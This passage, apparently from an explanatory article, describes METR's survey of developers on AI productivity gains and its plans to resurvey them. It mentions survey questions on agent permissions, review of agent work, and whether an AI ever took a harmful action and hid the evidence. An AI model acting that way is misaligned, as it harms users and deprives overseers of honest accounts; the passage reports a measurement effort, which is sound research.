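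Surveys are also cheap enough to repeat. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 with what they report then. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who can see a team's output without having to judge their own.

METR also collected survey data that has no counterpart in a trial. It asked respondents what permissions they give their agents, how they review the agents' work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. A two-hour task would rarely produce such an incident, and the public record of merged code would not show it. METR had not analyzed these answers when it published the survey.
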